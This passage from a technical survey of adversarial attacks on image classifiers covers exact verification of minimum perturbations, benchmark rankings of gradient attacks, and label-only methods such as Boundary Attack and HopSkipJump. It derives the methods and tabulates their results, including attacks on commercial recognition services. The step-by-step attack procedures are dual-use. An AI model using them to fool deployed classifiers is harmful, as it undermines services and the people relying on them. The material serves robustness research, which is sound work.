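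Verification programs avoid checking the patterns one by one. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) outlines the main approaches, one of which is mixed-integer programming. It gives each unit a variable b that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four conditions determine its output a:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ ub, a ≤ z − l(1 − b)

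The conditions force a = z when b = 1 and a = 0 when b = 0. A solver can minimise the distance over all inputs and all values of b, and rule out large groups of patterns at once. Allowing b to be a fraction as well makes the problem far easier, but the conditions then admit outputs that the real network can't produce, so the minimum over this larger set is a lower bound on the boundary distance.

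Finding the exact minimum perturbation is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow very rapidly with network size. Reluplex, an early verifier, could take a few hours on a single example for a network with five inputs and 300 hidden units. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports finding ℓ∞ minima on MNIST two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. It also reports a significant gap between the exact minima and the best available lower bounds on every network, with larger gaps on deeper ones, so quickly computed lower bounds aren't a good substitute for the true distance.

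Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to measure how far the Carlini and Wagner attack is from the true minimum. They trained a network with three layers of 24 hidden units on MNIST, where it was 97% accurate, and made a second version by adversarial training. They took ten test images and attacked each one towards all nine wrong labels. The attack's result gave a first upper bound on the minimum distance. Reluplex then either proved that no image within a smaller distance received the target label or found one that did, and a binary search narrowed the gap between the lower and upper bounds to 0.001. Many runs hit the time limit, so the table covers only those that finished.

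| Network and norm | Finished | Average distance, attack | Average distance, exact | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Only six runs finished for the ordinary network under ℓ1, which is too few to interpret. The improvements are larger than the average distances suggest, presumably because Carlini and colleagues calculated a percentage for each case and then averaged the percentages.

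These gaps are small compared with the threefold differences between DeepFool and its successors, and they are the most direct evidence that a good gradient-based attack comes near the minimum. But the evidence is limited. On the ordinary network, the finished cases were easier than the rest, with an average ℓ∞ distance for the attack of 0.042, compared with 0.063 over all 90. The experiment also left out the ℓ2 norm, for which Carlini and Wagner designed their attack. The network had 72 hidden units, while an ImageNet network has millions.

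Even on this small network, the true minimum was often 30% or 40% closer than the attack's result. Large gaps tended to occur on the same image. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact ℓ∞ distances were between 21% and 47% shorter than the attack's. In the worst cases, the gradient at the original image led away from the nearest point, and the search settled in a local minimum, a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the true minimum, gradient descent found it. Small random moves didn't help much, but they are the only option in practice because an attacker doesn't know where the true minimum lies.

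### Error bounds without an exact solution

Two weaker kinds of guarantee don't require an exact solution. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) considers only the images on a regular grid. If the network's scores can't change too fast between grid points, the shortest distance on the grid exceeds the true minimum by at most a fixed amount that depends on the grid spacing. A finer grid gives a tighter bound but has many more points, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change.

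Brau and colleagues prove their bounds for images that are already close to a smooth boundary. As Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues restate one of the results, for any angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees there is a band around the boundary in which the gradient at an image is less than θ away from the gradient at the nearest boundary point. If the boundary is flat, a straight path at an angle θ to the shortest one is 1/cos θ times as long, which is 15% longer at 30 degrees and twice as long at 60. If θ is known, multiplying the distance along the gradient by cos θ therefore gives a lower bound on the shortest distance. A curved boundary needs a further correction. The guarantee holds only inside the band, and for a large network the practical obstacle is the band's width, which depends on the network's first and second derivatives.

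### Ranking attacks under an equal budget

For full-size networks, Cinà and colleagues replaced the unknown minimum with the shortest distance that any attack in their benchmark, AttackBench, had found for each image. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each attack a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. A wrapper around the model counted the passes and kept the closest adversarial image, even if the attack returned a later, worse one. For fixed-budget attacks, the program repeated the attack at different values of ε to search for the smallest that succeeded.

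The score compares areas under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. Let A be the area for the attack under test and A* the area for the best distances, both measured up to ε₀, the distance at which the best curve reaches zero. With ρ for ordinary accuracy,

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack that always matches the best distance scores 100%. Lower scores are harder to interpret. For five correctly classified images with best distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, an attack whose distances are all 20% too long scores 90%, and one whose distances are all twice the best scores 59%. If the last best distance is 5 instead of 1.4, the attack that is 20% too long scores 98%, because the distant image raises ε₀. An attack can therefore score in the high nineties despite a sizeable error, so scores are better for ranking attacks on one model than for estimating how far they are from the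 minimum.

σ-zero led by a wide margin for ℓ0, with an average of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 against 85.3% for FMN in second place. DDN led for ℓ2 on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 its 92.9% was level with APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step sizes. A variant of APGD that aims at several wrong labels in turn led for ℓ∞, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. For ℓ1, the leaders were APGD on ImageNet and, on CIFAR-10, PDPGD, which adjusts a penalty weight as it runs. APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so a minimum-norm design isn't necessary for finding short distances. What nearly all the leaders share is that they normalise or project the gradient, and none of the top-ranked attacks keeps its step size fixed.

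Cinà and Rony, who co-wrote AttackBench, had also led the work on σ-zero and DDN. The benchmark's code is public, so others can check the ranking. AttackBench's result for DDN conflicts with the SuperDeepFool team's comparison, in which DDN did poorly on ImageNet. The benchmark did not include SuperDeepFool, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

DeepFool was among the worst ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, with an average of 40.6%, partly because it stops early. On the undefended network it scored 67.2% with about 28 passes, while the leading attacks scored up to 98.9% and mostly used 1,000 passes or more. The average also includes a score of about 1% on a model with obfuscated gradients, which give an attack little useful guidance. FAB, which scored at least 83% on the other four models, also fell to about 1% on this one, while DDN scored 83%. This is probably because DeepFool and FAB use the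 gradient's length to calculate the distance to the boundary, whereas DDN uses only the gradient's direction.

Implementation affected the results as much as the choice of algorithm did. One library's version of APGD scored about 26% for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, against 91% for the original, because it restarted the attack five times instead of once and used up its passes. The Brendel and Bethge attack ranked near the bottom of the table, mostly because it failed to start. On the undefended network it produced a wrong label for only 5.4% of the images, roughly the share the network misclassifies without an attack.

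### Combining attacks

No attack scored 100% on average, so different attacks found the shortest distance on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore built ensembles that run several attacks and keep the best result for each image. They start with an empty ensemble and repeatedly give more passes to whichever attack raises the average score most per extra pass. They also added a new attack, APGDmin, which uses APGD's gradient steps and adjusts the permitted perturbation length as FMN does. It sets the initial length with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like DeepFool's.

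They built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, scoring them against the best distances from the whole pool of attacks. The average ℓ2 score was 98.8% with 4,000 passes per image and 99.6% with 12,000. For ℓ∞ it rose only from 99.3% to 99.6%. Random restarts took 8,700 of the 12,000 passes in the ℓ∞ ensemble, so they find some closer points but need many passes to do so. DDN was in the pool but got no passes in the ℓ2 ensembles, because the best combination need not include the attack that does best alone.

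Scionis and colleagues also compared their ensembles with AutoAttack at its usual values of ε. For ℓ2, the ensemble with 12,000 passes found robust accuracies that were 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and AutoAttack did not do better on any of the 13 models. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model, whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack found robust accuracies that were 0.2 points lower on average. AutoAttack was therefore close to the best available estimate for ℓ∞, the norm that researchers test most often, but it clearly overstated the ℓ2 robustness of some models.

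The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so a point that all of them miss does not lower any attack's score. This affects a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues recommend, which is to reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because further passes can only lower the new curve. That is sound as long as the established curve stays where it is. But the established curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it more than the new defence's curve. Only exact distances, or a lower bound for the established defence, would settle which of the two is more robust.

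## Finding and following the boundary from labels alone

DeepFool and its successors calculate their steps from the network's gradients. An attacker without the weights can still estimate a gradient if the model returns scores, by changing one pixel slightly and measuring how much a score changes. If the model returns only labels, this estimate is almost always zero, because nearly every small change leaves the label the same. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) plots the Carlini and Wagner penalty for both cases. The penalty slopes down towards the boundary when computed from scores, but when computed from labels it is flat on both sides and drops suddenly at the boundary.

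All this attacker can observe is whether an altered image x′ meets the goal. Chen and colleagues write this as an indicator:

φ(x′) = +1 if x′ meets the goal, and −1 otherwise

An untargeted attack succeeds when k(x′) ≠ k(x), and a targeted one when k(x′) = t. In both cases, the minimum-norm problem is to minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to φ(x′) = +1. Neighbouring images can have different values of φ only near the boundary, which *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives as the reason label-only attacks must confine their search to a narrow region.

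### A first boundary point

The search begins at any image with φ = +1. For untargeted attacks, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, draw every pixel value at random between 0 and 255, and draw again if the classifier returns the original label. Chen and colleagues instead blend noise into the original image and increase the proportion of noise until the label changes, which gives a starting point closer to the original. A targeted attack starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to the target class, because noise is unlikely to receive one particular label out of 1,000.

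Every point on the straight line from x to the starting image s has the form (1 − α)x + αs, with φ = −1 at α = 0 and φ = +1 at α = 1. The attacker first queries the midpoint, α = 0.5. If φ is +1 there, the line crosses the boundary between 0 and 0.5, and otherwise between 0.5 and 1. Each further query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate a crossing to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. If x is a plain grey image the size of a CIFAR-10 image and s is random noise, the ℓ2 distance between them is about 16, so ten queries would locate the crossing to within about 0.016. The attacker takes the end of the final interval where φ = +1 as the first boundary point.

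The boundary point found by bisection is rarely close to x. The direction of the line is arbitrary, and the line may cross the boundary several times, in which case bisection may not find the crossing nearest to x. Brendel and colleagues remark that searching along a random line gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of the usual attacks. The attacker therefore has to move along the boundary to a point closer to x.

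### A random walk along the boundary

Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does this by trial and error. Let D be the ℓ2 distance from the current image to the original x. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel value from a normal distribution, scale the resulting vector to the length δD, and add it to the current image.
2. Project the result onto the sphere of radius D around x, so that the distance to x is the same as before, and query it.
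3. If φ = +1, move towards x by εD and query again. If φ is still +1, keep the new image. After a failure at either query, go back to the old one.

With ε = 0.01, each accepted iteration shortens the distance by 1%, and it takes 69 of them to halve it.

The projection and the inward move are necessary because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the line towards x. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step of length 0.1D increases the distance to x from D to about 1.005D, so random steps alone would drift outwards. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, prove a bound on the chance that a random step ends nearer to x. If all d values have the same variance and the typical step length is ℓ, the chance is at most about 4D²/(ℓ²d). For a step of 0.1D in a face image with 37,632 values, the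 bound is about 1%. The true chance is far lower because the proof uses a loose inequality.

The attack sets δ and ε from its own success rates. If the boundary is almost flat over the length of a step, about half of the steps at constant distance should land where φ = +1. A much lower share suggests that the boundary bends too sharply for that step length, so the attack reduces δ. It increases δ if the share is one half or more. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on how often inward moves succeed. As the image approaches a local minimum, smaller and smaller inward moves fail, and the attack has converged when ε reaches zero. Ten runs on one image ended at basically two different minima, at similar distances from the original.

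### Distances like those of gradient-based attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared Boundary Attack with three gradient-based attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. They report median squared distances per pixel value, which the table converts into root-mean-square changes in grey levels out of 255.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
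|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 52 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| DeepFool | 17 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 12 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Boundary Attack | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Boundary Attack's perturbations were close in size to DeepFool's on every network and smaller than Carlini and Wagner's on three of the four. That was a remarkable result for a method that uses only labels, but the comparison makes it look slightly better than it is. Brendel and colleagues ran the Carlini and Wagner attack with its default settings, and DeepFool's perturbations can be far from minimal, so matching these two attacks does not show that Boundary Attack's perturbations are near the true minimum.

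In the targeted tests, Boundary Attack's perturbations were larger than Carlini and Wagner's on all three networks, by 16% on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on VGG-19. In one example, the search started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image clearly showed a cat, with no visible trace of the dog, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

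Boundary Attack needed many queries. On ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images, it used 1.2 million forward passes, each of them a query, and no backward passes. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each. At the rate Google's image service allowed, Boundary Attack would take 11 hours per image. These counts are for running the attack until it converged, but the changes became almost invisible much earlier.

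Brendel and colleagues also attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities so that its own are pushed towards exactly 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss then nearly vanishes, and the fast gradient sign method failed completely. Boundary Attack still worked, with perturbations that were 8% longer on MNIST and 52% longer on CIFAR-10 than on the undefended networks. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes "fairly similar", which understates the difference on CIFAR-10, though even there the change was below one grey level. The defence hid the gradients but moved the boundary only a little, so an attack using only labels could still find it.

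They then tried two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand names and one for celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but they withheld these from the attack. For a few pictures the changes were as small as on ImageNet. Most were between about 8 and 25 grey levels, which left slightly noticeable noise in some pictures. The paper shows only five pictures for each model, so it demonstrates that such an attack is possible but does not measure how often it succeeds.

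### Where the queries go

Other researchers had less success with Boundary Attack on large images. Cheng and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, stopped it after 143,000 queries on MNIST, 220,000 on CIFAR-10 and 261,000 on ImageNet. Its average ℓ2 distances were 12%, 48% and 95% larger than those of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The ImageNet average, on a ResNet-50, was 3.77, while Chen and colleagues report a median of 2.71 after only 20,000 queries, also on a ResNet-50. Part of the difference must come from comparing an average with a median, since a few large distances can raise an average a lot. The software may matter too, because *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) notes that the version in Foolbox, a public library of attacks, is more efficient than the original program.

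Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, found that 84% of Boundary Attack's queries on ImageNet returned the original label. After each of these failed steps, the attack goes back to the previous image and draws a new direction from the same distribution. It uses the failures to adjust its step sizes but ignores their directions. Each failed direction still shows that the original region lies on that side of the current image, and a few hundred such answers, together with the successes, would indicate roughly which way the boundary faces. Chen and colleagues name these discarded steps as one source of Boundary Attack's inefficiency. Their HopSkipJump attack uses both kinds of answer, and after 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10 its median distance was a fifth of Boundary Attack's.

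Successful steps do not guide the next draw either. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) calls the search blind for this reason. Brendel and colleagues themselves suggested drawing steps from a distribution that reflects recent successes and failures, and later variants such as Biased Boundary Attack use better-informed distributions. The random walk also has no proof of convergence, so there is no guarantee of how close it will get after a given number of queries.

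### Rebuilding a score from noisy copies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, worked on the same problem at the same time and tried to recover the missing scores. They make many copies of an image, add slight random noise to each, and count how many receive the target label. If 30 out of 50 do, the image has a proxy score of 0.6. Near the boundary, this score rises smoothly as the image moves further into the target region, so it has a useful gradient, unlike the label itself.

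The attack estimates that gradient by comparing the proxy scores of x′ + σu and x′ − σu for random directions u, with σ = 0.001. It weights each direction by the difference in scores and sums the results. The search starts from an image of the target class. It then alternates between shrinking the permitted ℓ∞ distance from the original, as far as it can without losing the target label, and following the estimated gradient to raise the proxy score. This keeps the image close to the boundary, which is essential because further inside the target region all 50 copies get the same label and the proxy score is flat.

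The drawback is that each score takes many queries. With 50 copies per score and 50 points per gradient, a single gradient takes 2,500 queries. The scores are also imprecise. When the true share is one half, an estimate from 50 copies has a standard error of 7 percentage points, which can easily hide the effect of a small step.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on an ImageNet network, with randomly chosen target labels and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, about 13 grey levels. It succeeded on 90 of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. When the attacker could see all the probabilities, a similar attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. Hiding the probabilities raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold but did not prevent the attack. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for one of Clarifai's services, 2.7 million queries would cost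 about $6,500 for one image.

### Learning from accepted steps

The evolutionary attack of Dong and colleagues keeps the random walk of Boundary Attack but changes how it draws the steps. It stores a variance for every coordinate of the search space and draws larger random changes where the variance is larger. To each random step it adds an inward move of μ(x − x′), where x′ is the current image. If the result is closer to x and still meets the goal, the attack accepts it and updates a running average p of the accepted steps, in which older steps gradually lose weight. It then updates each variance cᵢ:

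cᵢ ← 0.999 cᵢ + 0.001 pᵢ²

Coordinates in which accepted steps have consistently moved the same way get larger variances. In each iteration the attack changes only a twentieth of the coordinates, favoring those with large variances. It adjusts μ, which controls the inward move, with an old rule from evolutionary computing that aims for one success in five trials. After each trial it multiplies μ by exp(P − 0.2), where P is the recent success rate, so μ grows when P is above 0.2 and shrinks when it is below.

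Dong and colleagues compared the three methods in untargeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images. The table shows each method's average squared distance for a ResNet-50, converted into grey levels.

| Queries | Proxy scores | Boundary Attack | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 | 52 | 21 |
| 5,000 | 62 | 37 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 17 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The comparison puts the proxy-score attack at a disadvantage, because Ilyas and colleagues designed it for the ℓ∞ norm and for targeted attacks. The evolutionary attack's advantage over Boundary Attack is largest at 5,000 and 10,000 queries, where its changes are five to six times smaller, and falls to a factor of two at 100,000. In attacks on ten pairs of faces through Tencent's commercial face-verification service, with at most 10,000 queries each, the evolutionary attack's changes were about 13 grey levels,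 compared with 33 for Boundary Attack.

Learning from accepted steps accounts for only a small part of the evolutionary attack's improvement over Boundary Attack. On the face-recognition network SphereFace, Boundary Attack's changes came to 6.7 grey levels after 10,000 queries. A simplified version of the evolutionary attack, with fixed, equal variances, reached 4.1. Learning the variances lowered this to 4.0, and using them to choose coordinates lowered it to 3.3. The full attack, which also draws its steps on a 45 by 45 grid and enlarges them to the image's 112 by 112 pixels, reached 1.5. Working with fewer coordinates probably accounts for most of this last gain.

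The learning helps so little because the update rule discards information about direction. Rejected steps affect only the success rate, so their directions are lost, as in Boundary Attack. Accepted steps enter each variance as a square, which removes the sign. The attack can therefore learn that a pixel matters, but not whether to make it lighter or darker.

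## HopSkipJump: estimating the boundary normal from labels

HopSkipJump (Chen et al., 2019) uses the information about direction that Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack discard. It makes a batch of tiny random changes at a boundary point, combines the resulting labels into an estimate of the boundary normal, and takes one long step along that estimate. Testing each change takes one query, compared with 50 in the proxy-score attack.

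### One iteration of the attack

The search starts from an image x̃ with φ = +1, either a noisy copy of x or, in a targeted attack, a picture of the target class. Iteration t then goes as follows:

1. Bisect the line from x̃ to x and keep the end of the last interval where φ = +1. This is the boundary point xₜ.
2. Draw B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1. Query xₜ + δu for each of them, where δ is a very small number, and average the products φ(xₜ + δu)·u.
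3. Rescale this average to length 1 and call it v. Query xₜ + ξv with ξ = ‖xₜ − x‖/√t. If φ = −1 there, halve ξ and query again until φ = +1.
4. Take xₜ + ξv as the new x̃ and return to the bisection.

The long step moves the point away from the boundary and usually away from x too, but the next bisection brings it closer to x than it was before the step. Suppose x is the point (0, 0) and the attack succeeds anywhere above the line x₂ = 1. A boundary point at (3, 1) is 3.16 away from x. If the estimate of the normal is perfect, the first step goes straight up by 3.16 to (3, 4.16), and the line from there back to x crosses the boundary at (0.72, 1), which is 1.23 from x. The second iteration reduces the distance to 1.07 and the third to 1.03, close to the minimum of 1.

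### Why the signed average points along the normal

For a targeted attack, let S(x′) be the classifier's score for the target label minus its highest score for any other label. For an untargeted attack, let S(x′) be the highest score for any label other than the original, minus the score for the original label. Then φ is the sign of S, the boundary is where S = 0, and the gradient of S at a boundary point is normal to the boundary.

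Very close to a boundary point, a smooth boundary is almost flat. A probe u that points towards the successful side gets φ = +1 and enters the average unchanged, while one that points away gets φ = −1 and is reversed, so it also points towards the successful side. Every term therefore has a positive component along the normal. The sideways components are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they tend to cancel.

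The sideways parts of the probes don't cancel completely, and in a large image their sum is much longer than the useful part along the normal. A random direction in d dimensions has a component of about 0.8/√d along the normal, so B probes contribute about 0.8B/√d in total. The sideways parts add up like a random walk, to a length of about √B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about 0.8√(B/d).

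For q probes at right angles to one another and a flat boundary, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* gives an exact formula:

mean squared cosine = (1 + (2/π)(q − 1)) / d

To derive the formula, let aᵢ be the component of the normal along the i-th probe. The signed sum of the probes has length √q, so its cosine with the normal is (|a₁| + … + |a_q|)/√q. Squaring the sum in the numerator gives q terms aᵢ², which average 1/d each, and q(q − 1) products |aᵢ||aⱼ|, which average 2/(πd) each. Dividing by q gives the formula. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, prove the same result for Sign-OPT, which averages signs in the same way but searches over directions from the original image.

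With 100 probes, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet, or angles of 82 and 89 degrees. HopSkipJump draws its probes independently, but in so many dimensions they are nearly orthogonal. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, analyse HopSkipJump's estimator with orthogonal probes and also get about 0.02 for ImageNet. Their analysis allows for a curved boundary, where the guaranteed cosine is lower but approaches the value for a flat boundary as δ shrinks. A cosine of 0.5, which is still an angle of 60 degrees, would take about 1,200 orthogonal probes on CIFAR-10 and 59,000 on ImageNet.

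This inaccuracy comes mainly from the fact that 100 directions cover very little of a space with 150,528 dimensions. Seeing only labels adds little to it. If the attacker knew the exact slope of S along each of the same 100 directions, the best possible estimate would have a mean squared cosine of q/d, or a cosine of 0.026 on ImageNet instead of 0.021.

### Setting the probe size and the tolerance

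The argument holds only near the boundary. If xₜ lies too far inside the successful region, every probe returns φ = +1, and the average of the random directions contains no information about the normal. This happens even at distances much shorter than δ, because a probe of length δ typically moves only δ/√d along the normal, which is δ/388 on ImageNet.

Chen and colleagues set δ to 1/d of the distance between x̃ and x, and they stop the bisection when the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) of that distance. The point the bisection returns is then within δ/√d of the boundary, which is also how far a typical probe moves perpendicular to the boundary. If the boundary is flat, about 16% of the probes still return −1 in the worst case.

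The choice of δ = 1/d comes from a theorem about bias. Chen and colleagues assume that xₜ lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of S changes at a rate of at most L nearby. They then prove that the cosine between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

The expected estimate is the average over infinitely many probes, so the bound covers only the error due to curvature and not the scatter of a finite batch, which is by far the larger error at B = 100. The bound tends to 1 as δ tends to zero. To keep it from getting worse as images get larger, δ has to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

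Ordinary numerical differentiation uses the smallest δ that rounding errors permit. In HopSkipJump, a smaller δ requires a point closer to the boundary, but finding one takes only a few extra bisection queries. Chen and colleagues tested several probe sizes on a CIFAR-10 network by comparing the estimates with the network's true gradients. Their default size gave a higher average cosine similarity than sizes 10 or 100 times larger or smaller. However, the default in this test was ten times the size they give for the algorithm itself. The larger size would make the labels more balanced, with at least 46% of the probes on each side of a flat boundary.

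At either size the probes are extremely small. For an ImageNet picture at a distance of 10, the algorithm's formula changes each colour value by about 0.00004 of a grey level. Ordinary image files store only whole grey levels, so a service that accepts nothing else would receive almost the same picture 100 times. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked two commercial face-recognition services. They rounded each probe before sending it and averaged the changes that remained. This works only if the probes are large enough for those changes to differ from one probe to the next.

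The boundary point always lies slightly on the successful side, so +1 tends to be the more common answer. To correct for this, HopSkipJump subtracts the mean label φ̄ of the batch:

estimate = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(xₜ + δu) − φ̄) u

If 84 of 100 probes return +1 and 16 return −1, the mean is 0.68. Subtracting it gives each +1 probe a weight of 0.32 and each −1 probe a weight of −1.68, so the rarer and more informative answers count for more. If the boundary is flat and the point is at the far end of the tolerance, the plain average's cosine with the true normal is only 61% as large as it would be at the boundary. Subtracting the mean raises this to 83%.

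Chen and colleagues also prove that subtracting the mean reduces the variance of the estimate whenever the expected label is at least on the order of 1/√B away from zero. With 100 probes, this is a split of about 55 to 45 between the two labels. The proof mixes labels of ±1 with labels of 0 and 1, so its exact constants are doubtful, but a direct calculation for a flat boundary gives the same order. In their CIFAR-10 test, subtracting the mean helped most when δ was badly chosen.

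### What the convergence theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of the ℓ2 attack, which uses the true gradient of S in place of the estimate. The theorem applies to a classifier with two labels. It assumes that S is twice differentiable, that its gradient doesn't change too fast, and that the gradient's length stays above some positive number everywhere on the boundary. The step size is ξ = ‖xₜ − x‖/t^q, with q between ½ and 1. If r is the cosine of the angle between the displacement xₜ − x and the boundary normal at xₜ, then

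0 ≤ 1 − r ≤ c·t^(q−1)

for some constant c. The displacement therefore becomes parallel to the normal. Such a point is a stationary point of the minimum-norm problem, but as the parabola in the discussion of DeepFool showed, it need not be the nearest boundary point.

The attack people run differs from the one in the theorem because its estimates are 80 or 90 degrees off and it sets q to exactly ½, just outside the theorem's range. The guaranteed rate is also slow. With q = 0.6, reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 300 times as many iterations, whereas the real attack completes only about 50 iterations within 25,000 queries. The theorem supports the general design, and Chen and colleagues used it to choose the step size, but it is little help in predicting how close the attack gets in practice.

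The smoothness assumptions, however, seem stricter than necessary. Chen and colleagues attacked a classifier that converts each MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and then applies a random forest, which combines many decision trees. This classifier has no useful gradient anywhere. With the pixel cut-off at 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

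### Why such poor estimates still make progress

It may seem odd that a step at 89 degrees to the normal is any use. The reason lies in the bisection that follows it. Suppose the boundary is flat, x is at a distance h from it, and the current boundary point is at a distance D from x. A step of length ξ whose cosine with the normal is c takes the image cξ further across the boundary. The rest of the step goes sideways in a random direction, which is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the displacement and so lengthens it only moderately. The bisection then shrinks the whole displacement by the factor h/(h + cξ), and the new distance is about

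D′ = √(D² + 2cξh + ξ²) · h/(h + cξ)

With c = 0.02, as on ImageNet, h = 1 and D = 40, a step of length 40 lengthens the displacement to 56.6 but also raises its height above x from 1 to 1.8. The bisection then brings the distance down to 31.4, which is 21% less than D, even though the step looked almost random. When D is much larger than h, the line from x meets the boundary at a shallow angle, so a small move across the boundary shifts the crossing point a long way.

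This advantage shrinks as the distance falls. At D = 2, only steps shorter than about 0.12 reduce the distance further. To get closer, the attack needs shorter steps or better estimates, and HopSkipJump provides both. Its steps shrink relative to the distance as 1/√t, and its batches grow as 100√t, which raises the cosine in proportion to the fourth root of t. In this flat example, the attack could make progress at D = 2 only after about 40 iterations. Real boundaries curve, and the rule of halving failed steps may shorten steps earlier, so the example shows only the general pattern of fast early progress that later slows.

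Chen and colleagues compared several rules for the step size on CIFAR-10. Dividing the distance by √t worked best. Dividing it by t or using it undivided was slightly slower, and steps of a fixed length did worse. Searching a grid of step sizes at each iteration eventually converged about as fast but used extra queries early on.

There is also a reason to save probes for later iterations. *GeoDA* (2020) presents an attack that estimates the normal with the same signed average, according to Mahmood and Rathbun's *Back in Black* (2021). The attack's error bound after t iterations is a sum in which iteration i, with Nᵢ probes, contributes a term proportional to λ^(t−i)/√Nᵢ. If λ is below 1, early errors count less than recent ones, so it makes sense to accept rough estimates at first and use more probes on later ones. The bound applies to GeoDA's own steps, but HopSkipJump may well benefit for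 the same reason, since it also corrects its position at every iteration.

### What a budget of queries buys

Bisection to a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line takes 18 queries on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet, even though an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values. Almost all the other queries are probes, since the long step usually takes only a few. The first five batches contain 100, 141, 173, 200 and 224 probes, or 838 in total. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows about five estimates of the normal, 5,000 about 16, and 20,000 about 42. The probes within a batch don't depend on one another, so an attacker can send them all at once. Boundary Attack can't do this because it searches one step at a time.

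For the ℓ∞ norm, Chen and colleagues change the bisection and the long step. The bisection limits every pixel change to a cap and searches for the smallest cap at which the attack still succeeds. The long step moves every colour value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate. Many of these signs are wrong. If the entries of the estimate and the true boundary normal behave like Gaussian variables, a cosine of 0.14 between the two vectors means that about 55% of the signs are right, and a cosine of 0.02 means 51%. The bisection also needs a finer tolerance of d^(−2), which takes 24 queries on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this version.

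### Results against earlier attacks

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and OPT, an attack that searches over directions from the original image. They used 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), and 100 images from ten ImageNet classes. Untargeted attacks all started from the same kind of noisy image, and targeted attacks started from the same picture of the target class. The table gives median ℓ2 distances after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

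| Data and goal | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 2.46 / 1.67 / 1.48 | 6.14 / 5.45 / 1.50 | 6.79 / 3.76 / 2.07 |
| MNIST, targeted | 3.26 / 2.24 / 1.96 | 5.41 / 5.38 / 1.98 | 4.84 / 3.90 / 2.49 |
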